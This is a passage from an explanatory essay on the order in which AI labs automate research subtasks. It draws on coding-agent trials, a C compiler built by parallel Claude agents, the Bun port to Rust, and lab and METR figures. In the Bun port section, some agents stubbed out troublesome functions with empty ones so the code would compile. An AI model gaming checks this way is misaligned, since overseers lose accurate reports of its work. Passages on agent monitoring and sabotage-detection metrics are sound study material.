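Labs also had commercial and practical reasons to focus on code. According to *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025), every lab serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate one job, AI R&D, and other abilities matter mainly for raising or earning money until the lab can no longer speed itself up much. Anthropic reports that handing more of AI development to AI systems is speeding up its own work.

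Douglas similarly told Patel that coding was immensely valuable and somewhat more tractable than other computer work, so it made sense to put the next researcher on it. He also said that researchers at the labs love working on the kinds of intelligence they respect. In his view, AI mastered mathematics and competitive programming first because people at the labs cared about being beaten at them but not at spreadsheets.

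These motives make it hard to learn much from comparing software engineering with other professions. AI may be better at programming than at accounting because code is easier to check, or because labs worked much harder on it. A comparison within AI R&D is more informative, because labs want good research ideas at least as much as working code. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* describes idea generation and taste as things nobody really knew how to train. The evidence about whether an idea was good is sparse and arrives long after the idea. If effort alone decided the order, research ideas should not have lagged so far behind code.

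The same essay lists tasks that labs could usefully train on without automating research as a whole. They include turning instructions into code, working out what the user really wanted, running experiments, fixing minor deployment problems, looking for suspicious logic, spotting anomalies in data, and flagging experiments that go wrong. A lab can generate many examples of these tasks with rewards. It can also record what its own researchers type and train a model to imitate them. Imitation doesn't require a verifier, so labs can use it to start on some of the work that the ordering claim puts later.

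*Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Coding* (Chowdhery, 2025), a talk for the startup Reflection AI, also starts from the feedback from running code. Chowdhery sees the difficulty in the next step, turning occasional correct answers into reliable behaviour across an entire engineering workflow.

### Tasks that an agent can check for itself

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave a more precise account in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (March 2026; "SWE" means software engineering). He had expected agents to do better on tasks that are easy and cheap to verify, but they did far better than he expected. He thinks he had overlooked that being easy to check helps both when a lab trains the model and when the agent is working on a task.

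While working on a task, the agent can write its own test suite or benchmark, run it, fix whatever fails, and repeat until the budget runs out. It will sometimes get confused or make a bad decision, but the next test run often exposes the mistake. Several agents can also write tests separately, so that one agent's misunderstanding doesn't ruin the whole check. This works when small changes can fix the problems the tests reveal, and when a good enough test suite is fairly easy to write and run.

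A made-up example shows how much catching mistakes could matter. Suppose a project takes 100 steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If it can't detect its mistakes, the chance of getting every step right is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If a test catches every mistake and the agent has up to three tries at each step, the chance of failing a step is 0.05³, and the chance of finishing the project correctly is about 99%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because tests miss some mistakes and an agent that has misunderstood a problem may well misunderstand it again.

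Greenblatt sorts tasks into three tiers:

- Self-checkable tasks, which the agent can check easily and cheaply while it works. For example, an agent writing the restart tool can kill a small job and see whether it resumes.
- Trainer-checkable tasks, which a lab can score during training but the agent can't easily check at work. For example, a lab could train an agent to say from the error log alone whether a crash came from the user's code or a faulty machine, using old crashes that engineers had already explained. When a new crash happens, nobody has the answer yet.
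- Hard-to-check tasks, which are difficult to score even in training. Whether the lab should have built the restart tool is one of these.

Greenblatt thinks the performance gap between self-checkable and trainer-checkable tasks is much larger than the gap between trainer-checkable and hard-to-check ones, though he presents this as an impression and doesn't measure either gap. This makes sense if most of the advantage comes from repeated attempts, because an agent that can't tell whether its answer is right gains little from more hours of work, however good its training was.

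The account's second dimension is how much a task depends on ideas that aren't already on the internet. Much software is a long list of separate tasks that an agent can work through. Software that runs on many machines at once or depends on clever algorithms is harder to build in small steps, because a poor initial design can undermine everything built on it.

Not much AI R&D is both cheap to check and light on new ideas. In this category Greenblatt puts:

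- writing an optimised version of an experiment or model design from a precise specification
- building well-specified internal tools
- improving prompts and scaffolds against a cheap benchmark
- making some applications of AI more efficient

He is unsure about building RL environments, because it's hard to verify that an environment is reasonable and unclear how much harm a batch of flawed ones would do. Tuning a full-scale training run doesn't qualify, because the lab can measure whether the run got faster and whether the model still learns as well only by running expensive experiments.

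### Greenblatt's trials

Greenblatt tested this using the Claude models of early 2026 and a scaffold he wrote. He chose two software projects that he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years. The agents did what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work. In one project, their program beat or nearly beat a large closed-source program in some respects, but it fell short in others and had bugs and missing features. In the other, they seemed on course to produce something impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source program of its kind. The code quality was low.

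Greenblatt spent an hour or two writing guidance for the agents on what to pursue, which metrics to use and how to set up the infrastructure, though he reused much of this on other tasks. He also had to remind them of their priorities, push them to keep going after they treated the work as finished, and tell them to clean up their code.

He then tried an AI R&D task, which was to improve something people had already optimised well. The agents made about as much progress as a strong human professional would make in between a few days and a bit over a week. They were not very good at finding ideas, choosing between them or deciding how much effort each deserved. They spent most of their time on small tweaks and waiting for runs to finish.

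Greenblatt describes the AI R&D task, like the software projects, as easy to verify with few resources. The agents could see at any moment whether they had improved the result, yet they made perhaps a tenth of the progress they made on the software projects, or less. This gap is therefore better evidence that new ideas matter than that checkability does. On small, fairly straightforward AI safety projects, his system did the equivalent of a day to a few weeks of work, which overlaps with the range for the optimisation task. He names poor judgement as the biggest obstacle on those projects.

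These are three tasks he doesn't identify, plus some research projects, and he made all the estimates himself. Something already well optimised is also hard for anyone to improve, though comparing the progress with a human professional's partly allows for this.

### A C compiler

In February 2026, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described a project that seems to fit the ordering claim almost perfectly, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Engineers have been writing compilers for C, a widely used programming language, for decades, so the main ideas are well known, and large test suites already exist. Carlini asked 16 agents to write a C compiler from scratch, without internet access, that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. After nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, costing just under $20,000, they had produced a 100,000-line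 compiler that could build a working Linux for three types of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

Carlini put most of his effort into the agents' environment, including the tests. He found that the verifier had to be "nearly perfect", because otherwise the agents would solve the wrong problem. When he noticed new kinds of mistakes, he wrote tests for them. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so he added a stricter system that ran the tests on every change.

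The agents made good progress while they had hundreds of small failing tests, because each could work on a different one. They got stuck on the Linux kernel, which is effectively one enormous test, because they all hit the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's work. Carlini solved this using GCC, an existing compiler that he could trust. His new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed, at least one of the selected files was at fault, and the agent could narrow it down by compiling some of them with GCC instead. The agents could already check whether the kernel worked, but they needed a test that also helped them locate the fault.

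Even so, a good check was sometimes not enough. Starting Linux on one type of processor requires a small piece of 16-bit code that must fit into 32 kilobytes. That limit is very easy to check, but the agents' version was more than 60 kilobytes, so the compiler has to call GCC for that part. Speed is also easy to measure, yet the programs the compiler produces are slower than GCC's with all optimisations turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems without fully succeeding. Earlier Claude models had done worse on the same project. So an easy check makes a task a good candidate for early automation, but when the task is automated also depends on how capable the models are.

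Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Simon Willison's summary of the review, *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), highlights Lattner's view that AI coding automates implementation, which makes design and stewardship more important. Lattner also expects AI to take over much of the work of rewriting programs and translating them between languages.

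### The Bun port

An engineer at Anthropic did a translation of this kind three months later. Bun is a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. Anthropic uses it in its coding tool Claude Code and bought the company behind it in December 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), explains that he was tired of fixing memory bugs one at a time, many of which the language Rust prevents automatically. But Bun had 535,496 lines of code in another language, Zig, and he thought three engineers who knew the code well would need about a year to rewrite it by hand.

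The Rust version of Bun had an unusually good verifier in Bun's existing test suite, which contains more than a million individual checks. The suite is written in TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version without changes. Success meant matching Bun's existing behaviour, so nobody had to write a new specification.

Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns in the code, and saved the result as a guide. He tried the process on three files, then started it on all 1,448. One agent translated each file, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth corrected them. The first compile produced about 16,000 errors, and up to 64 agents worked on them in parallel. The agents then turned to the failing tests, and in two days cut the number of failing test files from 972 to 23. Eleven days after starting, Sumner merged a version that passed the full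 test suite on all six platforms. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

The agents needed Sumner's supervision as well as the tests. When he asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced the troublesome functions with empty ones. He told the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds, and generally changed the instructions rather than fixing the code by hand. He also made the decisions the whole project depended on, including whether to port the program, whether to do it all at once, and whether to translate it line by line or redesign it.

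The new version had 19 known regressions, or things that had worked before and no longer did. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For instance, one line both checked a value and updated a list of files. Rust removes that kind of check from the version it builds for users, so the update disappeared too. The team has since fixed all 19. Willison (2026) checked a released copy of Claude Code in July and concluded that the Rust version was running on millions of devices.

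The speed of the port may have made it more practical as well as cheaper. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a manual rewrite estimated at nine months can take 18 months or more than two years, because engineers keep adding features to the old program and then have to add them to the new one. The old program changes very little during an 11-day port.

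### Live failures and code review

Agents also began early on some work that has no ready-made test. For example, Claude diagnosed a wave of crashing training jobs at Anthropic, although nobody had written a test for the fault. If ready-made tests alone decided the order, this kind of diagnosis would come later.

Greenblatt's version of the claim fits this case better. Once Claude had reproduced the crash, it could test possible causes itself by changing a setting and seeing whether the job still crashed. This suggests that agents will first take over failures they can reproduce quickly on a few machines. Failures like the GPU at ByteDance that silently miscalculated should take longer to automate. But the Anthropic case is one incident that the company chose to publish, and successes are more likely to get published than failures.

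Agents already do some code review, although the ordering claim puts it among the later subtasks. Anthropic's automated reviewer checks every change, and Sumner used two reviewing agents for each piece of translated code. Review includes at least two jobs, finding defects and judging whether the change is a good idea. A lab can use old bugs to train a model to find defects, and an agent can sometimes prove a defect exists by writing a test that fails. There is no such test for whether a change is a good idea. Agents took on defect-finding early, though not completely. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, a retrospective analysis found that Anthropic's reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

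### Other explanations for the order

Task length probably affects the order among tasks of the same type, but it doesn't seem to explain the order across types. Agents wrote most of the very large C compiler and completed the similarly large Bun port, but failed to write the compiler's 16-bit component. Greenblatt estimates that when tasks are easy to check and need no new ideas, agents succeed half the time on tasks about 20 times longer than in the broader task collection of METR, an organisation that tests AI agents.

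The supply of training data is harder to separate from checkability, because public code comes with millions of tests and pull requests and so is rich in both. Data clearly matters in some cases. Amodei told Patel that models were already pretty good at writing comments on code, which have no test but plenty of human examples to learn from. Two of Owen's interviewees expected a lack of data to hold back work that research papers don't describe. One spent much of their time dealing with problems on large clusters, and the other worked out the hidden design of AI chips to make code run faster on them. If data were decisive, agents should have been slow to diagnose cluster failures, but Anthropic's incident, which is only a single case, suggests they were not.

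Douglas himself gave a lack of context as one explanation in 2025. He told Patel that agents coped well with hard problems if they were well defined, but struggled with changes across many files and with vague tasks that required a lot of exploration. A year later, agents translated 1,448 files together in the Bun port, so the number of files was no longer much of an obstacle. But nearly everything those agents needed to know was in the code or in Sumner's guide. A specification for the restart tool depends on things that people might not have written down, such as how many spare machines the lab expects to have next month. A lack of context therefore seems to explain part of the delay in automating specification and direction, and labs can provide more context by writing more down.

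The harm a mistake can do is probably the most important addition to the claim about which subtasks are automated first. During the Bun port, agents ran commands that interfered with one another's work, and heavy tests crashed the machine several times. This was a nuisance but didn't affect users, who were still running the old version. A similar mistake on a live cluster could stop a training run. A lab can fairly easily tell whether a newly deployed restart tool works, but it would discover a faulty one after the tool had killed healthy jobs. Humans could therefore keep handling deployment for longer than you'd expect from how easy it is to check, unless the lab can try changes on a small cluster and undo them quickly. Owen similarly says that monitoring may need high reliability, though he rates it as easier to automate.

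A lab could keep people on a subtask even if an agent does it perfectly well. Two of Owen's interviewees thought researchers might need to know the details of an implementation to understand their results, and one said that writing the code personally was part of doing good research.

The best-supported version of the ordering claim is narrower: agents first take over work that they can easily check themselves, that needs few new ideas, and in which mistakes are easy to undo. The table lists the main subtasks roughly from earliest to latest and rates how well each can be checked, how much effort checking takes, and how much the work depends on new ideas. The ratings are approximate, and a subtask can move earlier in the order when someone builds a better check for it.

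| Subtask | Who can check the result, and how | Cost of checking | Need for new ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a program into another language | The agent, using the old program and its tests | Low | Low |
| Implementing a precisely specified feature | The agent, using tests it receives or writes | Low | Low |
| Fixing a bug that the agent can reproduce | The agent, by running the code again | Low | Low |
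| Diagnosing a live failure | The agent, if it can reproduce the failure | From minutes on one machine to hours on many | Usually low |
| Finding defects in a proposed change | The agent in part, by writing a test that fails; otherwise the bug shows up in use | Low to medium | Low |
| Improving something already well optimised | The agent, if a cheap benchmark exists | Low | High |
| Building an RL environment | The agent in part; some flaws appear only when a model trains on it | Medium to high | Medium |
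| Deploying a change to a live cluster | The agent or an engineer, but only after any harm has begun | High if it fails | Low |
| Tuning a full-scale training run | The lab, by running large experiments | Very high | Medium |
| Writing the specification | Colleagues and users, who may disagree | High | Medium |
| Interpreting an experiment's results | Researchers, through further experiments | High | High |
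| Choosing what to build next | Nobody with certainty, even months later | Very high | High |

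## How much of the loop have the labs handed to AI so far?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all published the share of their code that AI writes, and OpenAI and Anthropic have also published data on how their staff use agents. This is the best evidence on whether labs have handed over implementation first and direction last. However, nearly all of it comes from companies that benefit from looking advanced, and it mixes lines of code, hours, tokens and opinions.

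### The share of code that AI writes

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compiles figures for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, which engineers then approved. Chan and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 50% from Google's parent company. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, put OpenAI's share at 80%. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that engineers merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before the company launched Claude Code in February 2025.

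These figures cover only one subtask, writing code. Like the FORTRAN compiler's 100%, they don't measure how much of the thinking people still did.

### Did AI write 90% of Anthropic's code in 2025?

The share of code written by AI is an ambiguous measure even of how much of the writing AI does, as the argument over Amodei's prediction shows. In March 2025 he said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He added that programmers would still need to specify what the program should do and make the overall design decisions, so he was predicting the automation of one subtask rather than the whole job.

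Six months later, Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some of the companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei replied that it was true on many teams, but not uniformly. Several news articles reported the 90% figure without that qualification.

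Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* checked the claim soon after the Benioff interview, using Amodei's public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees. It concluded that AI wrote about 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams and roughly 50% across the company. The company-wide share was probably closer to 90% if useful throwaway scripts were also counted. The article therefore judged the prediction false in a straightforward sense, even if applied only to Anthropic rather than the whole software industry. It forecast that the prediction would come true about 9 to 15 months after Amodei made it.

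These were an outsider's estimates, but Anthropic's later figures fit them fairly well. In May 2026, 14 months after the prediction, the measured share of merged code attributed to Claude was "more than 80%". Anthropic's leaders were by then publicly estimating 90% or more. Anthropic explains in a footnote that the higher estimate includes scripts and experimental code, while the lower one counts only lines merged to production that its records can attribute to Claude. Those records are incomplete, and ordinary programs, not people, generated some of the lines not attributed to Claude.

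News outlets didn't always distinguish between the two. The Next Web put the share at 80% in its headline about the June report, while The Decoder put it at over 90%.

The share of code written by Claude depends on the denominator, meaning the code that counts towards the total. Suppose a team merges 1,000 lines in a week, of which Claude wrote 800, people wrote 100 and a program generated 100. The team also ran 4,000 lines of one-off scripts and experiments, of which Claude wrote 3,900.

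| Code included in the total | Claude's lines | Total lines | Claude's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All merged lines | 800 | 1,000 | 80% |
| Merged lines, leaving out automatically generated ones | 800 | 900 | 89% |
| All merged lines plus one-off scripts and experiments | 4,700 | 5,000 | 94% |

The team did the same work in every row. If 100 of Claude's merged lines were also not recorded as Claude's, the first figure would drop to 70%. So we can't use Google's 75%, OpenAI's 80% and Anthropic's 80% to determine which company has automated more unless all three count the same things. A company's own figures are comparable over time only if it keeps its method fixed.

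### Eight times as much code

Anthropic also measures how much code each engineer merges per day. The amount stayed roughly constant from 2021 to 2024, started to climb in 2025 when Claude could run code itself, and climbed faster in 2026. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

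If an engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and just under 20% of it isn't attributed to Claude, the unattributed part alone is up to 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 times everything the engineer merged in 2024. But engineers there say they write much less by hand than they used to, and one had written none for about five months. The calculation is rough, since it mixes a figure for the typical engineer with one for the whole company. Still, much of the unattributed code is probably generated automatically or is Claude's work that wasn't recorded as such, so people probably write considerably less than 20%.

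Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has modelled what the eightfold figure implies for researchers' productivity, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree with him. In a simple version of the problem, an engineer used to spend half the week coding and half on everything else, such as planning and discussion. If every line of code still needs as much of that other work as before, even infinitely fast coding can only double the output. An eightfold increase means that engineers now merge much more code for each hour they spend on the rest of the job. Either they now manage with less planning and discussion per line, or the additional lines matter less, or both.

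Redwood Research favours the second explanation. It guessed in 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value. A reader objected that merged code has to meet a company's standards, so the explanation would require a large drop in its quality. But well-written code can still do something that nobody much needed.

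Some of the extra work is clearly useful. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand in Anthropic's API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. The engineer supervising it estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would presumably never have spent four years of someone's time on those errors, so it didn't gain four years of engineering. The fixes became worth doing because Claude reduced the effort they required.

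The increase at Anthropic is also well above that in public projects. Bodkin and colleagues studied code from 224 organisations that publish AI software on GitHub. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the median regular contributor's output rose to about 2.8 times its earlier level, and to about three times among those with traceable AI use. The gap between these contributors and Anthropic's engineers is hard to interpret, because the contributors may use weaker models and fewer agents, and their AI use isn't always traceable.

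### How often agents finish a task

A more direct measure of delegation is what people ask agents to do and whether the agents succeed. Anthropic has another Claude model judge its employees' Claude Code sessions. A session counts as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

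This suggests that Claude now does some of the specifying as well as the coding, since these tasks have no clear specification at the start. However, the judge evaluates only the session, so if Claude's restart tool works today but kills a healthy job next month, the session still counts as a success. People also change what they ask for as models improve, so the open-ended tasks in May 2026 may have been harder or easier than those in November 2025.

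OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts its researchers' tasks by how long they would take a person. Agents' success rates generally rose from January to July 2026 for tasks of several lengths. Agents still needed a lot of steering, especially on complex tasks. Over the last six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours.

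The two companies count success differently. If an engineer has to stop the agent once to explain that slow jobs aren't dead, and the agent then finishes the restart tool, the task would probably count as a failure under Anthropic's method and as a success with one intervention under OpenAI's. OpenAI also leaves out tasks whose outcome its classifier can't determine. These probably include much of the work that is hard to check, so OpenAI's success rates are mainly evidence about subtasks that are easier to check, which are the ones AI would take over first if the ordering claim is right.

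OpenAI says it has met its goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Under this definition, people still choose and define the tasks and direct the work, so an intern can be very useful without taking over either end of the loop. The published figure on interventions covers tasks of up to eight hours, well short of a few days.

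### Work with a fixed score

Anthropic's most dramatic result comes from a test in which everything except the method is fixed. The company gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

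The task is almost ideal for an agent, which can rewrite and time the code over and over. The starting code also left a lot of room for improvement. Anthropic warns against reading 52 as a speedup in real training. When Greenblatt's agents worked on something that people had already optimised well, they made only days' worth of progress. So the test is good evidence that Claude has become much better at this kind of search, but it doesn't show how much faster Claude could make the lab's production code.

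Agents can also run a research project from start to finish if people supply a way to score the results. Also in April, Anthropic described giving a team of Claude agents an open AI safety question, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between how well the weak supervisor did alone and how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the question and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

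### What OpenAI's agents spend their effort on

OpenAI also reports that by mid-August 2026, its median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of computing a day at public prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

The organization as a whole was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, whereas before June agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this means 24.8 hours of agent running time for every eight-hour human day. That is about one agent running around the clock for each person at work, although people often run several at once. An hour an agent spends on a dead end counts as much as an hour it spends fixing a crash,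 so we can't conclude that agents do three quarters of the work.

OpenAI also sorted the tokens its agents used into Epoch AI's six phases. Use grew in every phase between January and August. In January, most tokens went to research and infrastructure code. That use kept growing, but agents also did much more monitoring of training runs and gave researchers much more technical help. High-level planning remained a very small share of the tokens agents produced.

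This matches the predicted order, but token counts exaggerate the pattern. An agent could recommend building the restart tool in a few hundred tokens and then use hundreds of thousands to write it, so planning might take up a tiny share of the tokens even if agents made all the decisions. OpenAI says that people still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system, and that statement is better evidence than the percentages.

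The growth in technical help also shows up outside the usage data. Researchers at OpenAI seem to be asking agents the questions they used to ask colleagues. Several teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal support channels also declined, and OpenAI isn't aware of the questions moving to another channel run by people. These declines are quite good evidence because they don't depend on an AI judge or on anyone's estimate of their own productivity.

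In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company started counting in January 2025. OpenAI points out that its computing power also grew a lot over that period, so agents may explain only part of the increase.

### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic tried to combine this kind of evidence into one number. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces a prototype index that rates the company's own AI R&D on Epoch AI's 0 to 5 scale. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages and other documents.

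In August, 26% of the work was at level 4, where AI leads and a person supervises, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic found no work at level 5. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, so roughly two thirds was at level 3, where people still direct the AI closely.

Anthropic's index may have found none partly because of how it defines level 5. Epoch AI rates one task at a time, so writing the restart tool could reach level 5 even if an engineer had asked for it. Anthropic's level 5 requires AI to do almost the whole loop without human involvement, from finding a problem and working out what to do about it to building, testing and deploying a solution. Some subtasks could well be at Epoch AI's level 5 and still not count as autonomous in Anthropic's index.

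The index covers more of the job than lines of code do, and it rose quickly. But it depends on what people write down and on somebody's judgement of who was leading. An engineer's private decision not to build something might leave no record, and such decisions belong to the part of the loop where AI has been used least.

### Who reads the code

It's less clear whether labs have also handed over code review. Google says that engineers approve its AI-generated code, but they could approve it without reading it closely. Anthropic already has Claude read every proposed change. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has written that he barely looks at raw code any more. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, said that staff now have little choice but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read what another has produced. He thought people were still reading the code one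 or one and a half model generations earlier.

Bodkin and colleagues found a similar trend in public AI projects. About 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use were still reviewed by another person, the same as in early 2024. Pull requests with AI use were reviewed somewhat less often, but this difference disappears when every contributor is weighted equally. For accounts that submit changes in bulk, the share reviewed fell below 30%. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had also fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests with AI use, and to 46% for the rest. Better code might partly explain this drop, but since it happened in both groups, it seems more likely that reviewers have too much to read.

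Anthropic has already automated most of the monitoring of its AI agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. According to Mint, an automatic monitor checked every action before the agent could carry it out and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people saw about 50 of them.

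### From more output to faster progress

Labs want AI to help them build better models sooner, and estimates of how much it does so vary enormously. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without AI, on projects they would have been doing anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought hard about the question.

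There is good reason to distrust such surveys. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey in it provided little evidence, because of the survey's small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to this kind of question. Answers also depend on whether a survey asks about speed or value. In another METR (2026) survey, published in May, which asked about the two separately, the median participant reported working three times as fast but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times.

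Anthropic employees' estimates of how much AI raises their productivity have kept rising. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by autumn 2026, employees using the company's best unreleased model felt about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. These estimates came from informal Slack polls and interviews.

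METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside look at any lab so far. METR spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It found that since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused this, and thought AI had caused most of it. People were still in control, and much of the acceleration came from researchers using AI as an assistant.

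So employees who felt 12 times as productive worked at a company whose models were improving about twice as fast. Both can be true, because an engineer's output is only one of the things that determine how fast models improve. Anthropic had been a little more cautious than METR. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said in August that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

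Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's estimate, because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The estimate also concerns how well models do "well specified tasks", as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes. Progress on choosing what to build could be much slower without lowering the figure.

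### Better measures

Chan and colleagues propose the most complete set of alternatives, with 14 metrics for AI R&D automation and its effects. They suggest tracking many of them at once, since each has faults.

| Source of data | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on AI R&D tasks; people, AI and mixed teams compared on the same tasks; how often oversight systems catch an AI told to sabotage the work; tests for misaligned behaviour; the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given ability |
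| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Operating records | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI's work under different levels of oversight; real attempts by AI to subvert R&D |
| Company data | Researchers' headcount and performance; how the lab divides its compute; compute as a share of R&D spending; what agents may do without human approval |

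Several of these would show directly which parts of the loop people have handed over. Time tracking is probably the most useful. Suppose an engineer used to spend 20 hours a week writing code and 5 reviewing it, and now spends 2 writing and 18 reviewing. The lab has automated the writing but given the engineer more review. The share of code would show only the first change. OpenAI's breakdown by phase is similar, but it covers how agents use their tokens rather than how people use their hours. Chan and colleagues suggest automatic time-tracking software, which would raise privacy concerns.

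A list of what agents may do without approval would be easier to produce and would settle some questions immediately. If the restart tool's agent may merge code into the main codebase but may not touch the live cluster, people still control deployment, whatever share of the code AI writes. Similarly, a survey run each time the lab makes a high-stakes decision would help show who controls the lab's direction.

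A lab could test whether people still add anything by giving the same kind of task to agents alone, people alone, and mixed teams. If the mixed teams do no better than the agents alone, the subtask is close to fully automated. These experiments are expensive, and the results depend on which tasks and people the lab picks. Data on defects would help show whether a lab has stopped reviewing code because the code is good or because nobody has time. The lab would have to compare changes that got different amounts of review, which would take months because some defects appear late.

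Company data are easy to collect but harder to interpret. A falling headcount would suggest automation, but a growing lab can automate half of everyone's work and still hire. Compute's share of spending could rise because agents have replaced people or because the lab is training a bigger model.

Bodkin and colleagues add measures that labs could take from transcripts of people's sessions with agents, including how concrete the human's instructions are and how often people inspect the results. If engineers' requests get steadily vaguer while the agents' work remains acceptable, the agents must be doing more of the specifying. The labs already have the transcripts, and both Anthropic and OpenAI use an AI model to classify them.

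### Where each subtask stands

The published figures aren't detailed enough to rate every subtask properly, but they allow rough placements on Epoch AI's scale. The ratings below describe typical practice at Anthropic and OpenAI in the second half of 2026, rather than the best case.

| Subtask | Approximate level | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Implementing a specified feature | 4 | AI writes 80% or more of the code, and engineers mostly direct it |
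| Fixing a bug that the agent can reproduce | 4 | Claude made over 800 API fixes under one engineer's supervision |
| Speeding up code against fixed checks | 4 to 5 | The speedup on Anthropic's test rose from about 3 to about 52 times |
| Running a well-defined experiment | 4 | OpenAI's "research intern"; Claude's safety project |
| Troubleshooting and diagnosing failures | 3 to 4 | OpenAI's researchers ask human colleagues for help less often |
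| Monitoring training runs | About 3 | OpenAI's agents do much more of it, but there are no success rates |
| Reviewing a change | About 3 | Claude reads every change at Anthropic, while people still approve code |
| Deploying to a live cluster | Unclear | No separate figures |
| Writing the specification | 2 to 3 | Claude often succeeds on tasks without a clear specification, but people set the goal |
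| Interpreting results | 2 to 3 | People at OpenAI still judge which results to pursue |
| Choosing what to build next | 1 to 2 | Planning is a minimal share of agents' output at OpenAI, and people set priorities |

The bottom rows are the least certain because the labs have published little about them. In Anthropic's one test of research judgement, Claude often proposed a better next step than a researcher who had gone off course, but suggesting a next step within an investigation is still well short of choosing which investigation to start. Agents may also be taking over specification faster than its rating suggests, because they settle parts of it while they write the code, and the labs' figures count both as coding.

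## Why is code that passes its tests often not finished work?

Agents have taken over implementing specified features more fully than most other subtasks, and labs can train models on this work directly because hidden tests can score the result. But an engineer who asks for a feature wants code the team can merge and keep using, and tests check only part of that.

Suppose the restart tool needs a function that finds a job's most recent checkpoint. The job names each checkpoint after the training step at which it saved it, such as `step_300`. An agent writes this:

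```python
def latest_checkpoint(folder):
    return sorted(os.listdir(folder))[-1]
```

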